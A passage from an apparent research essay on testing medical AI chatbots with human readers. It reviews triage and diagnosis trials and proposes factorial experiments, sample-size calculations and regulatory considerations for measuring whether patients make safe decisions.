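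The simulated patient was a poor guide to participants' results, probably because GPT-4o has extensive medical knowledge, despite a prompt stating that it had none. It probably mentioned the important symptoms and recognised good suggestions. Exam questions were no better as a guide. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of participants' responses were right.

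This is also a reason for caution about the tests in which simulated patients pushed back against a diagnosis.

### Trials in which people decided better

Some tools improve decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care for symptoms that a real patient had described. Participants chose once unaided and again after reading either ChatGPT's answer or the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app. Correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

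ChatGPT's flat average combines two changes in opposite directions. After reading its answers, participants recognised more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%) but fewer of the problems they could have treated at home (8.1%, down from 16.3%). There were too few emergencies for the rise to be statistically significant.

Kopka and colleagues' interviews with another 24 people suggest one reason. Some found the amount of information overwhelming and decided to see a doctor quickly to settle the matter. One had been fairly sure the problem wasn't urgent, then became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. A long answer can therefore lead to a worse decision even if it contains no false statements.

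In the randomised part of that study, the researchers entered the symptoms themselves, which removed the problem of patients leaving things out. Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) addressed that problem by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to one of five versions of an AI interviewer. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were 27.6% more accurate on average, but the AI counted as accurate if its list of five possible diagnoses included the right one. Only 1,228 users reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare with the list, and the study doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision.

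A model may also be more helpful to people who already know some medicine. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using a model got the diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students presumably know which details to give a model and which of its suggestions fit the case.

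Another experiment comes close to testing preference training by its effect on readers. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, had 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answer exam questions before and after reading an AI analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Two of the eight models were versions of the same small Llama model, one trained only by imitation and the other trained further with DPO:

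| | Imitation only | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Readers changed their answer | 30.9% | 19.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The last row fell because readers of the DPO version changed their minds less often in both directions. It should have risen if preference training had made this model's errors more convincing. The study collected only 939 judgements across all eight models, so the difference in that row reflects only a few cases, and the participants weren't patients. Still, the design is right, and a company with models from before and after preference training could repeat the study with thousands of patients.

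A much larger trial finished in July 2025. According to a registry record reproduced on the website Syfrah (2025), 6,360 adults in China used either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose one of 48 cases and choose a level of care. The record includes no results. They will need careful interpretation because the trial excludes people who finished too quickly, and the minimum time is three minutes for search users but six for DeepSeek users. This difference could leave the DeepSeek group with more participants who took their time and were careful.

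### Four outcomes worth measuring

Understanding is the easiest outcome to measure. Researchers should test it with questions, because nearly all readers of consent forms felt well informed regardless of how much they had learned. But comprehension tests usually cover only the content of the text, so the man on warfarin would pass by remembering the four-hour rule, even though following it would endanger him. At least some questions should ask what is true or what he should do next. Asking them the following day would also show whether he remembers the warning signs when he needs them.

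The choice of care is closer to actual harm. Bean and colleagues used five levels of care, the Chinese trial four, and Kopka and colleagues three. Taking a cold to an emergency department and staying at home with a heart attack count equally in a single accuracy figure, so researchers should report the two kinds of mistake separately. The choice is still only what someone intends to do about an imagined illness, and a person who is frightened or can't get time off work may do something else.

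Researchers must plant errors to find out whether people notice them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with a model's help. The invitation didn't reveal that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong, because people who expect errors look harder for them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants who began with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right.

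Kopka and colleagues report that people kept a correct choice despite wrong advice in 72% of cases with Ada and 61% with ChatGPT. However, the counts don't fit the rest of the paper. They include 170 people who started out wrong and got correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 of Ada's 301 users started out wrong. Researchers using such a measure should also report how often people reject good advice, because someone who rejects all advice will reject every error.

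The last outcome to measure is whether readers trust wrong answers less than right ones. Average trust is nearly useless for this. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend AI for medical purposes, although they had made no better choices. Shekar and colleagues compared trust in right and wrong answers and found it only slightly lower for wrong ones. The same comparison would suit experiments on warnings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), for example, tests a generic disclaimer against fuller information about risk. Trust ratings also miss people who doubt an answer but follow it because they have nothing better.

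### Separating accuracy, length and tone

None of these trials can say whether it was an answer's length, its tone or an error that changed people's decisions, because they compared whole assistants. A factorial experiment can, by varying each property independently. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, researchers could write one answer and change three things:

| Property | First setting | Second setting |
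|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Taking them hours apart doesn't make it safe" | "Taking them four hours apart makes it safe" |
| Length | The pharmacist's four points | The same points plus true background |
| Tone | "It seems best not to combine them" | "Do not combine them" |

Two settings for each of three properties give $2\times2\times2=8$ versions. Each reader gets one at random, says what they would do about the sore back, answers the comprehension questions, reports anything that looked wrong and rates their trust. Because the assignment is random, differences between the groups come from the text or from random variation.

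Suppose that these shares of readers make a safe choice, averaging over tone:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 74% |
| Contains the four-hour rule | 45% | 35% |

Length raises safe choices by 4 points when the answer is accurate and lowers them by 10 when it isn't. The average effect is a drop of only 3 points, which understates the harm of long, inaccurate answers. Someone worried about authoritative length needs to know the 14-point difference between the two effects, which is called an interaction. An experiment that used only accurate answers would have missed it and found that longer answers are better.

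Researchers can also use the eight versions to simulate a calibrated assistant by grouping readers who saw a firm, accurate answer with those who saw a hesitant, wrong one. To estimate how much harm honest hedging would prevent, they can compare this group with readers who saw a firm answer, whether it was accurate or wrong.

Writing the long version is the hard part, because if the added background includes anything that should affect the decision, the experiment measures content again. Clinicians have to check the background for such information. Results from one question may not carry over to others, so a full study would need a range of topics, including some where readers have a chance of spotting the error.

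Researchers already test assistants this way. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on 60 cases, each under 16 combinations of conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The product recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. When friends or relatives in the prompt played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The same method would work for testing patients, by varying the answers they read instead of the assistant's prompts.

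Researchers should not give real patients dangerous answers, so they have to test the versions with errors on volunteers imagining a case and correct the errors afterwards. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* ended with a warning that no professional had validated its example scenarios. Real patients could still take part in a comparison of accurate answers that differ in length and tone.

### How many readers it takes

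Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in correct choices from 50% to 60%. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and $z_\beta=0.84$ gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real:

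$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2}\approx 385$$

The comparison therefore needs about 770 people. By the same formula, the Oxford trial's 600 responses per group were enough to reliably detect a gap of about eight points in the choice of care, so the trial may have missed a smaller benefit or harm from the chatbots.

A factorial experiment can test the average effects of length, accuracy and tone with the same 770 readers. If they are spread evenly over the eight versions, about 385 see a long answer and 385 a short one, and they also divide evenly by accuracy and by tone.

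Interactions need more people. The average effect of length is the difference between two averages, each based on half the readers. The interaction between length and accuracy combines four averages, each based on a quarter of them. Each of those has twice the variance and there are twice as many, so the result has four times the variance:

| Effect of 10 points | Averages compared | Readers needed |
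|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | about 770 |
| Length × accuracy | 4 | about 3,080 |
| Length × accuracy × tone | 8 | about 12,320 |

If the effect is half as large, each of these sample sizes quadruples. The last row is for testing the full suspicion about long, authoritative answers, that length and a firm tone together make an error especially hard to resist. A smaller test would give everyone a wrong answer, short and hesitant for half of them and long and firm for the rest. It would need only 770 people, but it couldn't separate the effect of length from that of tone.

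### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines could encourage this kind of research, but they mainly cover what researchers disclose about the study they chose to do. CHART, published in August 2025, is a guideline for studies of chatbots' health advice. Its 12 items, listed in *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, cover the model's version, the prompts, how the researchers judged performance, and the sample size, among other things. None is specifically about answer length, reading level or what patients understood.

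A study can therefore follow CHART without involving patients. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* and *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* both did so. Both also calculated readability, so researchers do report reading level on their own initiative. Another text-only study, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all five chatbots it tested. It states that its findings don't establish user comprehension or real-world safety, and calls for direct testing with users.

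TRIPOD-LLM extends a guideline for models that predict diagnoses and outcomes. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* shows that it can be used for research with patients. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to published research on kidney medicine. The review's summary covers data, prompting, code sharing, fairness and the setting where people would use the model, which few of the studies addressed. The summary doesn't mention answer length, reading level or patients' understanding.

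Regulators have long expected user testing for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each group of intended users if mistakes in using it could cause serious harm. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users ($1-0.9^{15}$), but only a 37% chance of revealing one that affects 3%. Fifteen people are too few to measure how often an answer misleads people, though they are enough to find a confusing button.

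The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions that the intended user can readily understand, but this requirement doesn't clearly cover advice that a chatbot writes anew each time. Neither document sets a length or reading grade for such advice. Whether either applies depends on the product's intended purpose, so a general assistant may fall outside both if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators consider testing with human users before any deployment.

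Regulators would have little research to draw on. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found four eligible studies, all of older systems that follow fixed rules. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a 2025 review, included four studies of language models, none of which let patients enter their own symptoms.

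### Cost and speed

User trials can be quick, though the usual objection is that they take too long compared with an AI judge, which can grade thousands of answers overnight. Kopka and colleagues recruited their 600 participants in three days and paid each about half a euro for four minutes' work. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, and at that rate the 3,080 readers needed to test the interaction between length and accuracy would cost about £7,000. Doctors' time for writing and checking the versions would probably cost more.

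Publication takes much longer than data collection. The Oxford trial's last participant finished in October 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, newer models had surpassed all three models in the trial. A company running its own trial wouldn't have to wait for a journal, but outsiders would have to trust the company's account.

Trials with patients who are actually ill are slower. Breda and colleagues ran theirs for about ten months, and fewer than one user in ten reported a diagnosis to check. But such trials are the only way to learn what people do about their own symptoms, so they make most sense for a product aimed at patients, after the obvious problems have been found with cheaper tests and fixed.

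A factorial experiment doesn't have to be repeated for every model, because its texts are fixed and it measures how readers respond to length, tone and errors. Those responses probably change more slowly than the models do. Live conversations need testing more often, because a new model may ask better questions or put its advice in a different part of the answer. Automated grading can check facts frequently, but a high grade isn't evidence that patients will choose well.
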